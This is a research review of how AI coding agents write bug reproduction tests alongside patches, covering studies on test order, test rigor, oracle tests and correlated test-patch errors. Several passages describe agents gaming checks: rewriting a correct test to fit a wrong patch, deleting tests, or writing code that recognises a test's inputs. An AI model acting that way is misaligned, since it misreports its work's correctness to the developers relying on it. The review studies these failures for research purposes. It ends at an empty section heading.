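
In *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair*, Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026) compared writing the test before the patch with writing it after. They used Passerine, an agent that repairs bugs in Google's own code. The Google developers who reviewed its patches strongly preferred those that came with a reproduction test, because the test gave them more confidence in the patch. The researchers therefore studied cogeneration, in which one agent produces both the patch and the test in a single trajectory.

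They collected 120 bugs that people at Google had reported between May and September 2025, in six programming languages. For each bug, a developer had already written a fix and a fail-to-pass test, which the researchers kept as the held-out test. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, and received one of five instructions:

- write only a patch
- write only a reproduction test
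- write both, in any order
- write the test first, confirm that it reproduces the bug, then write the patch
- write the patch first, then the test

The agent made 20 attempts at each bug under each instruction, 12,000 attempts in all, with at most 25 steps per attempt.

Whether the agent wrote its test before or after the patch made almost no difference to the patches. The patch passed the held-out test in 17% of attempts when the agent wrote its test first, 18% when it wrote the test last, and 18% when it could choose the order. The number of bugs with at least one successful attempt out of 20 was also similar for all three orders and for the agent that wrote only patches.

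Free order fixed eight bugs that the patch-only agent never fixed, and missed four that the patch-only agent did fix. This is weak evidence of an advantage, because the patch-only agent fixed each of its four bugs only once in 20 attempts, and free order fixed seven of its eight only once. An agent with a 5% chance of fixing a bug on each attempt has a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of fixing it at least once in 20 attempts. If two agents both had that 5% chance, then almost half the time one would fix the bug and the other wouldn't. Cheng and colleagues also think that chance may explain these differences.

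Attempts took more steps when the instructions put the test first than when they put the patch first or asked only for a patch, because the agent had to run the test, then debug and repair it when it failed in unexpected ways. The extra steps could matter because attempts were limited to 25 steps, and running out was a common way to fail. Some agents spent their steps pursuing errors from a broken test. All three ways of writing both a test and a patch used about as many tokens as writing the test alone, so a team that wants a test anyway can get the patch for few extra tokens.

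The agent's behaviour under each instruction shows how far it followed them:

| Instruction | Edited a test file | Edited a test before other code | Ran tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch only | 25.6% | 2.3% | 75.2% |
| Test only | 68.4% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Both, free order | 43.8% | 24.5% | 74.0% |
| Both, test first | 55.7% | 78.7% | 77.5% |
| Both, test last | 54.3% | 4.2% | 70.5% |

The middle column counts only attempts that edited some file. When the agent could choose, it usually began with the patch, and only about a quarter of the time with a test. It seems to have treated its first explanation of the bug as reliable enough to start on the fix.

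The figures in the table also make the comparison somewhat weaker. The agent edited a test file in only 55.7% of its attempts under the test-first instruction, and the patch-only agent ran tests in three-quarters of its attempts. If writing the test first does help, the comparison would hide some of the effect because the agent didn't always follow the instruction. The models Google might use today are also much stronger than the one tested, which fixed the bug in fewer than one in five attempts, and Cheng and colleagues note that newer models could change the result.

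Free order was the best choice for Google because it produced both a correct patch and a fail-to-pass test for the most bugs. The most common failure was a patch without a test. Usually the agent had written a test and then deleted it, in most cases because it treated the test as a temporary aid. In SWE-agent's 2024 demonstration, the model also deletes `reproduce.py` before submitting. Clearer instructions should be able to stop agents from deleting their tests.

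### Whether the order changes the test

In Google's experiment, writing the test after the patch yielded candidate tests for more bugs than any other order. This apparent advantage is unsurprising, since an agent that already has its patch can write a test that passes on it, even when the patch is wrong and the test should fail.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this danger on small, self-contained programming tasks. They had five language models write ten solutions to each task from its description and kept only the incorrect ones. Where several remained, they chose the one that failed the fewest reference tests. Tests written before any code exposed about 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code exposed about 14%. Asking the model to reason step by step before writing the tests didn't remove the difference.

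Seeing the faulty code apparently makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake. In the web shop, an agent that has just deleted the `+ 1` from `page_count` sees a function that returns 2 for 25 results, and it may write a test that expects 2. An agent that has seen only the customer's complaint would be more likely to work out that 25 results need three pages.

This is a good argument for writing the test first, but it comes from a different setting. Konstantinou and colleagues picked faults that are hard to catch, in short programs with a full written description. An agent repairing a repository has a vaguer description and reads the buggy code before it writes anything. Tests written first also missed about three-quarters of the faults, so a model that misunderstands the task can evidently write a wrong test even without a wrong patch to mislead it. This may partly explain why the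 test-first agent at Google produced no more correct patches than the others.

### Test-first instructions with other models and systems

Nobody seems to have repeated these two experiments with the strongest models of late 2026, but several smaller comparisons cover other models. In the most direct one, Gloaguen and colleagues also tried their prompts on the 200 issues in their normal, unfixed state. Sonnet 4.6 resolved 71.5% of the issues when told to reproduce the issue, fix it, and check that the reproduction no longer failed, and 72.0% when given only the issue text.

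GPT-5.4 mini rose from 60.8% to 67.5%, but it reached 69.0% with a prompt that only asked it to edit the codebase to address the issue and didn't mention reproduction. Any explicit instruction may have been enough to produce the gain. The differences could also be chance, because with 200 issues each figure is uncertain by six or seven points in either direction.

A test-first prompt may also lead an agent to break code unrelated to the bug. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) tried such a prompt on 100 issues with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model they had compressed to run on consumer hardware. The agent resolved 31 issues with or without the prompt, but with it the agent produced 75 patches instead of 86, and those patches broke 9.94% of the regression tests, up from 6.08%. Alonso and colleagues conclude that telling an agent to follow a test-first procedure without telling it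 which existing tests to check is counterproductive.

The study's figures give reason for caution about the difference in test failures. Almost the same number of patches broke at least one regression test, 26 under the default prompt and 25 under the test-first prompt. Most of the difference comes from three patches to Django, which broke every regression test for their issues and account for 603 of the 799 failures. For two of those issues, the agent with the default prompt had submitted no patch, so it could not have broken any tests. When the researchers also gave the agent a map from source files to the tests that cover them, the failure rate dropped to 1.82%, though the agent resolved 29 issues, slightly fewer than before. Telling an agent which existing tests to run may well be more useful than telling it when to write a new one, but this sample is too small to be sure.

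Samples are even smaller in studies of "skills", documents of instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence on skills for test-driven development. With one skill, an agent solved 4 of 14 tasks instead of 3 and used almost 80% more tokens. With another, it solved 7 of 10 instead of 8 and used about a third fewer tokens. In each case, the number of solved tasks changed by only one. The survey also describes an experiment in which instruction files stored in a repository led agents to run more tests, without a corresponding rise in resolved issues.

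Some systems build testing into the scaffold instead of leaving it to a prompt. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) describes one called DeskCheck, which requires the model, at several stages of the repair, to trace through the code without running it. The researchers switched off only this reasoning and kept the generation and running of tests. On a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark than SWE-bench Verified, the reduced system resolved 53% of issues with the model MiniMax-M3, the same share as plain mini-SWE-agent, which has no such testing stage.

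With all the reasoning restored, DeskCheck resolved 68%. The largest gain, from 61% to 68%, came from making the model reason about inputs and expected outputs *before* it generated tests. The researchers restored the stages one after another, so this gain might have been smaller on its own. It still suggests that working out what the program should do helps an agent more than having another test file.

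*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) requires tests to be written before the patch. One part of the system writes the reproduction tests, and other parts then propose and debug patches until the tests pass. No part can change the tests once the repair has begun. With its own tests, TDFlow resolved 68.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified that it could run. Given the developers' held-out tests instead, it resolved 94.3%, at about a quarter of the cost per issue.

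This experiment varies the source of the tests but always puts them before the patch, so it can't show whether the order helps. It does show a risk of enforcing the order strictly. TDFlow did worse with its own tests, falling below other leading systems, and Han and colleagues attribute this mainly to its inability to correct a wrong test later. An agent that is free to choose can fix a wrong expectation when the code reveals the mistake, but it can also change a correct test to fit a bad patch.

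A small experiment in *SWE-Doctor* (2026) suggests that an average over all issues may hide how much the result depends on the quality of the reproduction test. It compared mini-SWE-agent with a reduced version of a system that bases its repairs on reproduction tests, using GPT-5.4-mini on 50 issues from SWE-bench Pro. The reduced system resolved 60% of the issues where the reproduction test was fail-to-pass, more than mini-SWE-agent did. The two had the same resolution rate on issues where the test still failed after the reference patch.

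## How the quality of the reproduction test changes the repair

Agents solve far more issues when given a good test, but telling them to write their own has made little difference. Test quality explains most of this gap. In one experiment, good reproduction tests raised an agent's resolution rate by 8.5 percentage points, weak ones had no effect, and wrong ones lowered it. An agent that writes its own tests produces all three kinds and can't reliably tell them apart, so the gains and losses partly cancel out.

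### One bug, two patches and three tests

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* illustrates the difference with an issue from SymPy, the algebra library. When SymPy printed a fraction whose denominator had the form 1/X, it left out the brackets around the denominator. This changes the expression's value. For example, 6/(1/2) is 12, but 6/1/2 is 3, because division runs from left to right.

SymPy decides whether to add brackets by checking the type of the expression, and the check didn't recognise this pattern. The developers' patch widened the check. The wrong patch in the example leaves the check unchanged and simplifies the expression so that the pattern disappears. The output becomes `c*(a**3+b)`, which has the right value, but the faulty check still applies to other expressions.

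The paper compares how three reproduction tests respond to these patches:

| Class of test | What the test requires | Original code | Developers' patch | Wrong patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rigorous | The exact output for two expressions | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Lax | Any output except the known wrong one | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Misaligned | The output `c*(a**3+b)` | Fails | Fails | Passes |

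A rigorous test accepts the reference patch and rejects most wrong ones. A lax test accepts the reference patch but also many wrong ones. A misaligned test rejects the reference patch. Rigorous and lax tests are both fail-to-pass, so a benchmark such as SWT-bench gives them the same score.

All three tests fail on the original code, so running them there doesn't help an agent choose between them. With the lax test, the agent could stop after writing either patch. The misaligned test is more harmful, because it would still fail after a correct patch and give the agent a reason to discard that patch. The mistake in the misaligned test is easy to make. Its expected output is mathematically correct, but the test accepts only one way of writing it.

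### Sorting tests with deliberately wrong patches

To find out whether a fail-to-pass test is rigorous or lax, researchers have to try it on wrong patches. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* adapts mutation testing, a technique in which testers plant small faults in a program to see whether its tests notice them. Here GPT-5-mini writes altered versions of the reference patch, called mutants. Its instructions describe four common kinds of bad fix:

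- hide the symptom, for example by catching the exception that the test looks for
- apply only part of the fix, such as a change to one of two places that need it
- add a shortcut for the test's own input and leave the faulty code as it was
- replace the key operation with a similar but wrong one, such as `>=` for `>`

In the web shop, a shortcut mutant would pass `reproduce.py` by returning 2 for 20 results at 10 per page, while using the old formula for everything else. The model writes 56 mutants of each kind and another 56 without specific guidance, for a total of 280 per issue.

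Each mutant then runs against both the generated test and the developers' held-out test. The laxity rate is the share of all mutants that pass the generated test but fail the developers' test. The paper classes a fail-to-pass test as lax if this rate is at least 0.202 (57 or more of 280 mutants) and as rigorous if it is lower. A run on the reference patch is enough to identify misaligned tests, so that step doesn't use the mutants.

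The laxity rate is useful for comparing tests, but it doesn't estimate how many of an agent's own wrong patches a test would accept. The model that writes the mutants is given both tests, without being told which is the developers', and is instructed in the published prompt to write patches that pass one and fail the other. Agents don't produce their own wrong patches that way. Calculating the rate also requires the reference patch and the held-out test, which an agent working on a new issue doesn't have.

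### Giving an agent tests of each class

The researchers next measured how each class of test affects a repair. They took tests that four systems had already written for SWT-bench: e-Otter++, AssertFlip, OpenHands, and a generator from the company LogicStar AI. This gave them 1,578 usable issue-test pairs. They gave each pair to OpenHands running GPT-5-mini and told it to change the source code until the test passed. The same agent also attempted each issue without a supplied test.

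| Class of test | Pairs | Resolved without the supplied test | Resolved with it | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% | +8.5 |
| Lax | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% | 0.0 |
| Misaligned | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% | −3.6 |

Across all 1,578 pairs, the average gain is only about two points, so supplying a test would seem to make little difference if the tests were not sorted by quality.

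Even without a supplied test, the agent was prompted to write a reproduction script, run it, and run it again after the fix. The experiment therefore measures how much more a supplied test helps than whatever the agent would have written. On this reading, a lax supplied test is about as useful as the agent's own script, and a rigorous one is considerably better.

The cause of the gain is less certain because the test classes were not assigned to issues at random. Generators probably write better tests for clearer issues. The agent resolved only 44.5% of the issues in the misaligned group without help, so those issues were harder from the start. Comparing the same issues with and without the test removes this difference in difficulty. But the gain could still depend on the issue, for instance if rigorous tests are easiest to write when the correct behaviour is easiest to specify. A stronger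 experiment would give the agent a rigorous, a lax and a misaligned test for the same issue.

The pairs also overlap, since the same issue can appear with tests from up to four generators. The agent attempted each issue only once without a supplied test, so one lucky or unlucky attempt can count in as many as four pairs.

The boundary between rigorous and lax is somewhat arbitrary as well. The researchers used the median laxity rate, so the two groups are the same size. With a stricter boundary of 0.05, the gain was 8.6 points for the 315 rigorous tests and 2.5 for the 789 lax ones. With a looser boundary of 0.5, it was 5.6 points for rigorous tests and 0.0 for lax ones. Rigorous tests did better at every reported boundary, but the difference was largest at the median. Lax tests may therefore be slightly useful, particularly those with low laxity rates.

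The results also vary by generator:

| Source of the test | Rigorous | Lax | Misaligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LogicStar | +13.8 | +0.2 | −9.4 |
| e-Otter++ | +6.4 | −3.4 | −3.9 |
| AssertFlip | +5.2 | −3.3 | −12.6 |
| OpenHands | +4.9 | +2.2 | +0.7 |

Rigorous tests produced the largest gain for every generator, though LogicStar's tests account for more than half of the total. The harm from misaligned tests is less consistent, and those from OpenHands did none, perhaps because the repair agent was also OpenHands with GPT-5-mini and would often have written a similar test itself. The size of the harm is also uncertain, because the figures in this table imply an average loss of about 5.5 points from misaligned tests, while the main result gives 3.6.

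Whether a test generator helps or hurts an agent can depend on the proportion of its tests that are wrong. Of LogicStar's 430 tests, 53 were misaligned, and its tests raised the agent's overall resolution rate by about five percentage points. AssertFlip had 127 misaligned tests out of 325, and its tests lowered the rate by about the same amount.

### Giving the agent the test that will grade it

How much could a perfect test help? *ORACLE-SWE* compares it with four other kinds of information that an agent normally has to find for itself:

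- **Reproduction test:** the code of the held-out fail-to-pass tests and the command that runs them.
- **Regression tests:** the names of the existing tests that must still pass, and the command that runs them.
- **Edit location:** the parts of the code that the reference patch changes.
- **Execution context:** the chain of function calls that leads to the failure, or to the code that needs editing, with the surrounding code.
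- **API usage:** the function calls that the reference patch adds or changes, with the definitions of those functions.

The researchers added each kind separately to SWE-agent's prompt and told the agent to trust it fully. They used issues from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark of more recent issues. The reproduction test helped most on all three, and the regression tests helped least.

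The researchers also gave the models two kinds of information at a time, with similar results. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o resolved between 58.9% and 68.0% of issues with any pair that included the reproduction test, and between 39.8% and 44.0% with any other pair. GPT-5 resolved 80.0% of the Python issues in SWE-bench Pro when it had the reproduction test and the edit location, but at most 48.2% with any pair that lacked the test. With all five kinds of information, the success rate was at least 97% in every combination of model and benchmark tested.

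These results are an upper bound on what a reproduction test can contribute, because the supplied test also grades the patch. The agent knows in advance how its patch will be graded and can keep editing until it passes. TDFlow's 94.3% with the developers' tests is an upper bound for the same reason. Developers' tests also often check more behavior than a single generated test. For one Django issue about error codes in database constraints, the supplied material included eight test functions, which checked, among other things, how constraints compare with each other, how they print, and which error they raise.

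An agent that has the grading test might also cheat by writing code that recognises the test's inputs. The researchers read 50 patches and found none that did anything like this. But knowing the grading criterion also helps an agent that doesn't cheat, so the result is still an upper bound.

### Tests from a stronger model

A second experiment in *ORACLE-SWE* doesn't use the held-out tests. A stronger model first spends up to 50 steps producing one of the five kinds of information from the issue and the repository. A weaker model then has 70 steps to repair the bug with that information. The researchers compared the result with the weaker model working alone for 120 steps, on 100 issues from each set. The table shows the gain in percentage points:

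| Issues | Stronger model | Weaker model | Reproduction test | Execution context | API usage | Edit location | Regression tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | +26 | +14 | +8 | +12 | +4 |
| SWE-bench-Live | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | +24 | +14 | +14 | +8 | +4 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Python | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | +28 | +9 | +11 | +6 | +2 |
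| SWE-bench Pro, Go | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | +19 | +10 | +12 | +6 | +2 |

The gains from reproduction tests are too large to plausibly be due to chance, even with only 100 issues in each set. The tests also shortened the repair. On the Python issues from SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5 averaged 19.5 steps with a supplied reproduction test and about 39 with any of the other kinds of information.

The test probably helps largely because it gives the weaker model the stronger model's understanding of the issue. But the two models together also resolved more issues than the stronger model did alone, including at least five in each set that neither model had solved by itself. Some of those may have been luck, since another attempt at a hard issue sometimes succeeds.

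This experiment is much closer to real use than the one with the grading tests. But a model might gain less from a test it wrote itself, because that test would reflect the same understanding of the issue as the patch.

### Repair with tests from dedicated generators

Dedicated test generators have so far produced smaller gains. Zhang and colleagues gave tests from their generator, ReProAgent, to two existing repair systems running Qwen3-Coder. SWE-agent received the tests in its prompt, and Agentless used them to filter the patches it had written. SWE-bench Lite, in the table, is a 300-issue subset of SWE-bench.

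| Repair system | Benchmark | Resolved before | Resolved with ReProAgent's tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-agent | SWE-bench Lite | 143 of 300 | 153 |
| SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified | 317 of 500 | 327 |
| Agentless | SWE-bench Lite | 93 of 300 | 100 |
| Agentless | SWE-bench Verified | 188 of 500 | 201 |

These gains of two to three percentage points are each small enough to be chance, although it's somewhat reassuring that all four are positive. With Qwen3-Coder, about 60% of ReProAgent's tests were fail-to-pass, so a small average gain is roughly what a mixture of good and bad tests would produce.

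The same researchers found a larger gain when they put the tests in a simple repair loop. The model writes a patch, runs the reproduction test, and tries again if the test fails, for up to five rounds. The loop resolved 120 issues in SWE-bench Lite, up from 99 without the feedback, and 226 in SWE-bench Verified, up from 194. Some of this gain could come from the extra attempts, since the version without feedback had no test result to prompt another round.

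In an earlier study, *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google*, Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2025) built an agent that only writes reproduction tests. It produced a fail-to-pass test for 28% of 80 bugs that people at Google had reported. LIBRO, an older method that prompts a model without letting it explore the code, did so for 10%. When Passerine, Google's repair agent, received the generated tests along with the bug reports, it found plausible fixes for 30% more bugs and needed fewer steps.

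That figure probably represents a handful of bugs, since it is a relative increase and only about 22 of the 80 bugs had a fail-to-pass test. The researchers also identified the good tests using the developers' fixes, which don't exist yet for a new bug. The generated patches were plausible but not confirmed as correct.

### Why a fail-to-pass test may still not help

The clearest evidence against dedicated test generators comes from *SWE-Doctor*, which replaced mini-SWE-agent's own reproduction step with each of three generators in turn. The agent used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, and each version ran on the same 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The original agent resolved 74 issues, compared with 71 using e-Otter++, 71 using Issue2Test and 73 using AssertFlip.

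Wrong tests explain only part of this. On the issues where the generated test was fail-to-pass, the agent resolved one fewer issue than before with e-Otter++ (out of 50), the same number with Issue2Test (out of 42), and two more with AssertFlip (out of 70). On the remaining issues, it resolved two or three fewer with each generator.

These results agree with *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* where the two studies overlap, even though that paper found an 8.5-point gain from rigorous tests. It also used tests from e-Otter++ and AssertFlip, and when its rigorous and lax tests are counted together, e-Otter++'s fail-to-pass tests added about two points and AssertFlip's added nothing. GPT-5.4 may also write fairly good reproduction tests itself, which would leave a generator less room to improve on them.

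One Django issue shows how a fail-to-pass test can lead an agent to an incomplete patch. Django's admin pages displayed Chinese characters in stored JSON data as escape codes such as `\u4e2d`. The bug affected both the form for editing the data and the page that only displays it, which use separate code. The test from e-Otter++ checked only the form. The agent corrected the form, saw the test pass and submitted its patch, so the display page still showed the escape codes.

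The test was correct in what it checked, and the developers' patch would have passed it, but it covered only half of the problem. When the agent's patch passed the test, the agent treated the work as finished. *SWE-Doctor* reports that this pattern recurred among the issues that the agent solved with its own reproduction step but not with a generator's fail-to-pass test.

### Using a test for more than its verdict

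The full SWE-Doctor system tries to avoid both incomplete and misleading tests. It first lists each behaviour the issue requires and writes a test for it. A language model then runs each test under a debugger and records where the failure seems to start, how it spreads, and what values the variables have. The repair agent receives these records but is not told to make the tests pass. Before submitting a patch, it must go through the list of behaviours again.

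Across five models, the system resolved an average of 75.7% of the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for mini-SWE-agent. On the Python bug reports in SWE-bench Pro, it resolved 59.4%, compared with 50.5%. The average cost per issue rose from $0.23 to $0.43 on SWE-bench Verified and from $0.52 to $0.64 on SWE-bench Pro.

The improvement on SWE-bench Pro was almost the same whether or not the generated tests were correct. The resolution rate rose from 57.1% to 65.4% on issues with fail-to-pass tests, and from 48.4% to 57.6% on issues where the tests still failed after the reference patch. A test with a wrong expected value can still run the faulty code, and a debugger can show what that code does. The wrong value does less damage if the agent isn't trying to make the test pass.

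The 50-issue experiment in the previous section is too small to separate the effects of the tests from those of the debugging. On issues with fail-to-pass tests, the reduced system, which had no debugging stage, probably solved nine of 15, one more than mini-SWE-agent. On issues with wrong tests, adding the debugging stage raised the solve rate from 40.6% to 53.1%, which would be four more issues out of 32.

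The evidence for the system as a whole is better. Over five runs on 50 issues from SWE-bench Pro, the system resolved an average of 54.0%, compared with 42.4% for mini-SWE-agent, and neither one's rate varied much from run to run.

An agent can also write several tests and use them to compare patches. In the earlier Google study, Cheng and colleagues scored each of Passerine's fixes by the share of generated tests it passed. When they chose the highest-scoring fix from a pool of 20, it was plausible in 70% of cases. A wrong test does limited harm here. If every fix fails it, all the scores drop equally and the ranking stays the same. A test that raises one wrong fix above the others is more dangerous, though the results of the other tests may offset it.

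*REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of scoring with a rewritten bug report. The system expands the issue into a structured document that covers the steps to reproduce the bug, the expected behaviour and the likely cause. It then writes a patch and ten test scripts from this document. If the patch passes all ten scripts, the system submits it. Otherwise it revises the document, the tests and the patch, for up to four rounds.

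The researchers tested the system on 100 issues from each of three benchmarks. The table shows the results with DeepSeek-V3.2, including a version in which a language model judges the document directly and no tests run:

| System | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trae-agent, an existing repair agent | 28% | 35% | 11% |
| REAgent with a model's judgement | 26% | 34% | 14% |
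| REAgent with tests | 37% | 46% | 21% |

Without the tests, REAgent did about as well as Trae-agent, so running them seems to matter a great deal. But the tests may have helped partly by catching patches that couldn't be applied to the code, which even a poor test might do. On SWE-bench Verified, 83% of the full system's patches could be applied, compared with 58% for the version without tests.

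After four rounds with DeepSeek-V3.2, only 30.5% to 46.0% of REAgent's test scripts were correct, depending on the benchmark. Kuang and colleagues counted a script as correct only if its reproduction tests failed before the reference patch and passed after it, and its regression tests passed before and after. When they asked the same model for tests directly, without the structured document, no more than 16% met this standard.

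## How an agent's own test comes to approve a wrong patch

Agents often submit wrong patches that pass their own reproduction tests. Sometimes the test contains the same mistake as the patch. In other cases the test is correct but doesn't cover the input that the patch gets wrong. An agent can also change a correct test so that its patch passes, or stop checking as soon as any check passes.

The rows below show how these routes differ in the web shop. In each, the agent removes the empty third page by deleting the `+ 1` from `page_count`. The function then correctly returns 2 for 20 results but also returns 2 for 25, which need three pages.

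| What goes wrong | How the agent comes to accept this patch |
| --- | --- |
| Shared misreading | It thinks the customer wants only full pages to count, so its test expects 2 pages for 25 results. |
| Missing cases | Its test tries only 20 results. |
| Copied value | It runs the patched function on 25 results, sees a 2, and writes 2 into the test as the expected value. |
| Revised test | Its test correctly expects 3 pages for 25 results and fails, so it changes the 3 to a 2. |
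| Early stop | It meant to try more inputs, but `reproduce.py` passes and it submits. |

These are honest mistakes, unlike deliberate gaming, where an agent tries to get a pass by deleting a test or writing code that recognises the test's inputs.

### One misreading in both the test and the patch

An agent's own test won't reveal that the agent has misread the issue. If the agent believes that only full pages count, its test expects 2 pages for 25 results. The test fails on the original code, which returns 3, and passes once the agent removes the `+ 1`. The agent expects both outcomes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which the agent forms one interpretation of the specification and derives both the program and the tests from it.

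In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) asked agents to write finite-element code, which calculates how an object deforms by dividing it into many small pieces. One task was to compute the stress in a metal bar that becomes stronger once it has stretched permanently. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model misinterpreted one of the material's parameters and used the same misinterpretation to calculate the expected results for its tests. The code passed those tests but failed four of the five held-out checks.

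The study covered 17 tasks. Six models attempted each task five times in each of two scaffolds, for a total of 1,020 runs. In 249 of these runs, the agent's submission failed the held-out checks. Language models read the records of those 249 runs to find out why the agents' own checks had missed the problem. They found that in 71 runs (28.5%), the code and the agent's reference calculations shared an error or an untested assumption.

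That share is approximate, because the three models that labeled the runs all agreed in only 104 cases, and a fourth model decided the rest. The tasks also differ from bug repair, because the agents wrote new functions from detailed descriptions, and bug reports are usually easier to misread.

### How often the test and the patch are both wrong

For bug repair, the best figures come from a cogeneration experiment in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*. OpenHands, running GPT-5-mini, wrote a patch and a reproduction test in the same trajectory for each of 433 issues. The researchers then ran each patch on the developers' held-out tests, and each test on the original code and the reference patch:

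| | Test is fail-to-pass | Test is not fail-to-pass | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch is correct | 233 | 34 | 267 |
| Patch is wrong | 80 | 86 | 166 |
| Total | 313 | 120 | 433 |

The patch was wrong for 38.3% of the issues and the test for 27.7%. If the errors were independent, the patch and the test would both be wrong for 0.383 × 0.277 = 10.6% of the issues, or about 46. They were both wrong for 86 issues (19.9%), which is 1.87 times as many and far too large a difference to be chance. The patch was wrong for 72% of the issues with a wrong test and for 26% of the issues with a fail-to-pass test.

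Nearly half of the 166 wrong patches (80, in the lower left cell) came with a fail-to-pass test. According to the paper, the agent stopped in these cases because its test passed on its own patch. These tests were lax, since they accepted both the wrong patch and the developers' patch.

The 86 issues in the next cell don't all involve a shared misreading. Some tests may have had a mechanical fault that would make them fail on any patch. More importantly, harder issues make both a wrong patch and a wrong test more likely. Suppose half the issues are hard, with a wrong patch 60% of the time and a wrong test 45% of the time, and the rates for the easy half are 17% and 10%. Even if the errors are independent within each half, both the patch and the test will be wrong for (27% + 1.7%) / 2, or about 14%, of all issues. That is well above the 10.6% expected if the errors were independent across all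 issues, even though the patch and the test don't influence each other.

Another experiment in the same paper allows a rough check on this explanation. OpenHands with GPT-5-mini wrote tests and attempted patches for the same issues in separate runs, without seeing the tests when it wrote the patches. On the 397 issues with usable results, the patch was wrong for 60% of those with a wrong test and about 28% of those with a fail-to-pass test. The test and the patch were both wrong on the same issue about 1.5 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

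So a good part of the correlation appears even when the test and the patch come from separate runs. The difficulty of the issues probably explains much of this, though two runs of one model could also misread an issue in the same way. Sion and April cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people had developed independently also tended to fail together. The increase from 1.5 to 1.87 is consistent with an extra effect from writing the test and the patch in one trajectory, but the size of that effect is uncertain because the agent made only one attempt at each issue.

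Writing the test and the patch together can still be worthwhile despite the correlation. The agent resolved 61.7% of the issues when it wrote both and 58.7% when asked only for a patch. Writing both also raised the share of its tests that were fail-to-pass from 60.5% to 72.3%. Working on the patch seems to help the agent write a better test on average, even though the remaining errors in the two tend to coincide.

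### Tests that leave out the case the patch gets wrong

Poor coverage was the most common problem in the finite-element study, where the judges found it in 182 of the 249 failed runs (73.1%). In one of these runs, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote code to simulate how a solid object vibrates and tested it only on a perfect cube lined up with the axes. All its tests passed, but testing on a perfect cube can't expose errors in how the code handles distorted blocks. The code failed a held-out check on an object divided into such blocks.

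A test can also reach the right case but check too little about it. Zhipu AI's model GLM-5.2 checked its version of the same program for general properties that any correct solution has, such as a symmetric stiffness matrix (the table of numbers describing how the object resists deformation). Many incorrect solutions have these properties too. A similar test for the web shop might require that the page count is never negative and never falls as the number of results grows. The patch that deletes the `+ 1` would pass this test. The judges found this reliance on general checks in 70.3% of the failed runs, and in more than half of them it occurred alongside poor coverage.

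Less often, the assertion was too loose. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, wrote a test whose margin of error was larger than the movement it was supposed to measure, so a program that reported no movement would have passed. The model's code failed all six held-out checks.

These percentages describe only failed runs. Hamdi and colleagues didn't classify the tests of agents that submitted correct code, and some of those tests may have covered just as little. Poor coverage leads to a wrong patch only if the agent also makes an error that the test misses.

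A model that writes good code doesn't necessarily write good tests. In a separate part of the study, models wrote code and tests without being able to run anything. Claude Fable 5.1 produced correct code in 87.1% of its attempts, the best result of 15 models, but on average only 49.9% of its tests both accepted the reference code and rejected the researchers' faulty versions. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.4% on code and 82.6% on tests.

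Adding more tests doesn't help if they all repeat the same assumption. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write a verifier, a program that decides whether any proposed solution to a task is acceptable. The agent tests its verifier on good and bad solutions that it writes itself. In a task based on a Django issue, GPT-6 Astra's verifier rejected any patch that edited a file named `__init__.py`, although the task allowed such edits. The agent fixed several technical problems until the verifier accepted its good sample and rejected its bad ones. But the good sample edited `query.py`, and none of the samples edited an `__init__.py` file, so they could not reveal this error.

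Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing. The agent confirms that its check works on the solution it has in mind and never tries a solution that would challenge the check. In their study, the verifiers' main error was rejecting valid solutions, whereas this section is about approving wrong ones. Across 19 models, the verifiers rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. The agent's testing has the same weakness in both cases. An agent that tries its `page_count` patch on 20, 30 and 40 results has tested only exact multiples of the page size. The Django example is one of eight such verifiers that the researchers selected to explain failures they had already seen, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

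Agents' tests also leave out behaviour that the request didn't ask them to change. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten models on series of 20 requests drawn from the histories of real Python projects. The agent starts each request in a new conversation and builds on the code it wrote for earlier requests. Held-out tests check every submission, but the agent doesn't see the results. The first failure in a series was most often a regression, where the agent met the new request but broke something that had worked. A language model classified 44% of these first failures as regressions.

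In one series, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote some decorators, which are Python functions that modify other functions, for one request and had to change them for a later one. It searched the project's history for earlier behaviour to preserve, found that the latest commit had added the decorators, and concluded that there was nothing to preserve. It then redesigned them, and two held-out tests for the earlier request failed.

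### Fitting the test to the patch

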